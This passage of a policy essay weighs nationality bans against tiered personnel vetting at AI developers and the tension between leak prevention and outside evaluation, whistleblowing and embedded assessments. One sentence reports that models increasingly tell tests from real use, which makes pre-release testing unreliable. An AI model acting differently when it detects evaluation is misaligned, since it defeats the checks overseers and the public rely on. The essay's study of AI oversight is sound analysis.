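The argument over vetting became urgent in early June 2026, when the president issued a memorandum directing the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models. Just Security reports that the memorandum listed "assisting with personnel vetting" as one possible form of help.

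On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. It also cut off its own foreign employees' access to them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. According to a report in The Information that Just Security cites, officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models. Objections from industry kept that idea out of a June executive order.

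Barring foreign staff has some logic. American export law already treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. Some governments can also threaten a worker's relatives at home, and RAND cites reporting that China intimidates and coerces people abroad on a scale no other country matches. A nationality rule is quick to apply and doesn't require anyone to judge an individual's loyalty.

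Such a bar would also exclude a large part of the workforce. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Many of those who left would find work with foreign competitors and take their knowledge with them. A bar would also have missed Kevin Mallory, Schultz and Abouammo, who were all American. The survey of scientists after the China Initiative suggests that a bar would also make people less likely to tell officials about an approach, because they would expect suspicion.

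Just Security recommends vetting individuals, with more scrutiny for more sensitive access. Most people would need only an immigration status check and a search of official sanctions lists. Those who query unreleased models or test for dangerous abilities would also face a review of their foreign contacts. The few who could move raw model weights or switch off safeguards would undergo something closer to a government clearance, including questions about their finances and continued vetting.

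Nationality would still matter in this system. Just Security notes that existing licence exceptions for partner countries do not extend to Chinese nationals, and that the policy under arms-export rules is to refuse them licences. It expects that companies will keep some Chinese employees away from weapons-related tests, regardless of their personal records.

Gekker and colleagues also favour government-supported background checks for sensitive jobs, because ordinary commercial checks cover little beyond criminal records and past employment and so miss foreign contacts and financial pressure. The experts they consulted ranked this idea tenth for cost-effectiveness and left it out of their ten most important priorities. As examples of the threat, they cite North Korean workers using false identities and Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whose espionage convictions a judge has since thrown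 out. A good identity check might stop the North Korean workers. But Ding began copying files about three years after Google hired him, so his case supports monitoring large uploads more than it supports stricter vetting at hiring.

Employment law can also hinder deeper vetting. A company in California that hires an outside firm to prepare an investigative report on someone must tell that person, get written consent and let them request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent checks on foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that federal agencies could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. This would protect the agencies' sources, but a tester who lost her job because of an error in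 her file might never find out what it was. The failed prosecutions under the China Initiative make that a serious objection. A right to have an independent official review the file would partly address it.

The dispute is less relevant to many contractors, because a clearance-style investigation could easily take longer than a five-week annotation job. It makes more sense to confirm an annotator's identity, give her access to very little, and reserve expensive vetting for people who can see a lot.

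### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Every measure that makes it harder for a contractor to give information to a foreign service could also make it harder to give information to someone who ought to have it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, and that most efforts to manage AI risks remain voluntary. Companies also use their most capable models internally before outsiders see them. An outside evaluator may therefore be one of the few people who can tell the public that a developer's safety claims are wrong.

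The division into four groups can hide safety problems from testers as well as secrets from foreign services. Suppose one tester finds that a model helps with a dangerous task, a second learns that the developer has skipped the repeat test, and a third hears that the release date has moved forward. A foreign service that recruits one of them gets only a fragment, as the company intended. But none of the three knows enough to realise that the company is about to release a model it knows to be unsafe.

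RAND's higher security levels would sharpen the conflict between preventing leaks and allowing outside examination. At SL4, RAND proposes giving leak prevention priority over other organisational goals. A developer that took this literally could refuse almost any outside examination, citing security even if its real concern was embarrassment. But at SL3, RAND also calls for an expert outside team to attack the developer's defences, with employee credentials and access to the code. If a company can safely give such a team this access, it is hard to see why it could never let outsiders test its models.

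One solution is to give a few evaluators deep access instead of giving many evaluators limited access. *Embedded assessments*, in which outsiders work inside the developer, would do this. The literature borrows heavily from other fields. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), for example, cites a Defense Department manual on compartmented information and the American drug regulator's unannounced factory inspections. These precedents are useful, but AI evaluators are still working out what to look for, whereas drug inspectors know fairly well what a contaminated production line looks like.

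Evaluators with deep access to AI systems would be attractive recruits for a foreign intelligence service. They should accept need-to-know limits on technical details, disclose their other clients and use the same reporting route as everyone else. In return, the developer should not be able to veto their conclusions. Evaluators can report publicly that a model failed three of five tests without revealing the instructions that made it fail.

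Delaney and colleagues make a similar distinction between public and confidential reports. They think companies can publish a summary of how their AI systems might misbehave, but should give regulators most details of their defences against insiders in confidence, because a published list would also reveal the gaps. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it means the public must trust a regulator to read the confidential part properly. The researchers warn that reports are useful only to the extent that the regulator can assess them.

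Whistleblowing raises the same problem for people who are not official evaluators. AI developers could adapt the whistleblower exception in President Obama's 2011 order and state in their contracts that no confidentiality clause stops a contractor from taking a safety concern to a regulator. Investigators should also keep reports of wrongdoing separate from files on possible spies. Otherwise, a company may start reading a tester's messages because she complained about a skipped test.

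A complaints process that contractors trust would also protect secrets. RAND points out that a recruiter can pretend to be anybody and adapt the story to the listener. The recruiter may pose as an ally to an employee who thinks AI companies are too secretive or are moving too fast. A worried contractor whom nobody in the company will listen to is more likely to answer a stranger who says he is a journalist or a safety campaigner. The stranger may well be telling the truth, but before telling him anything, the contractor can look up his organisation independently and call its published number, or take the concern to a regulator whose identity is not in doubt.
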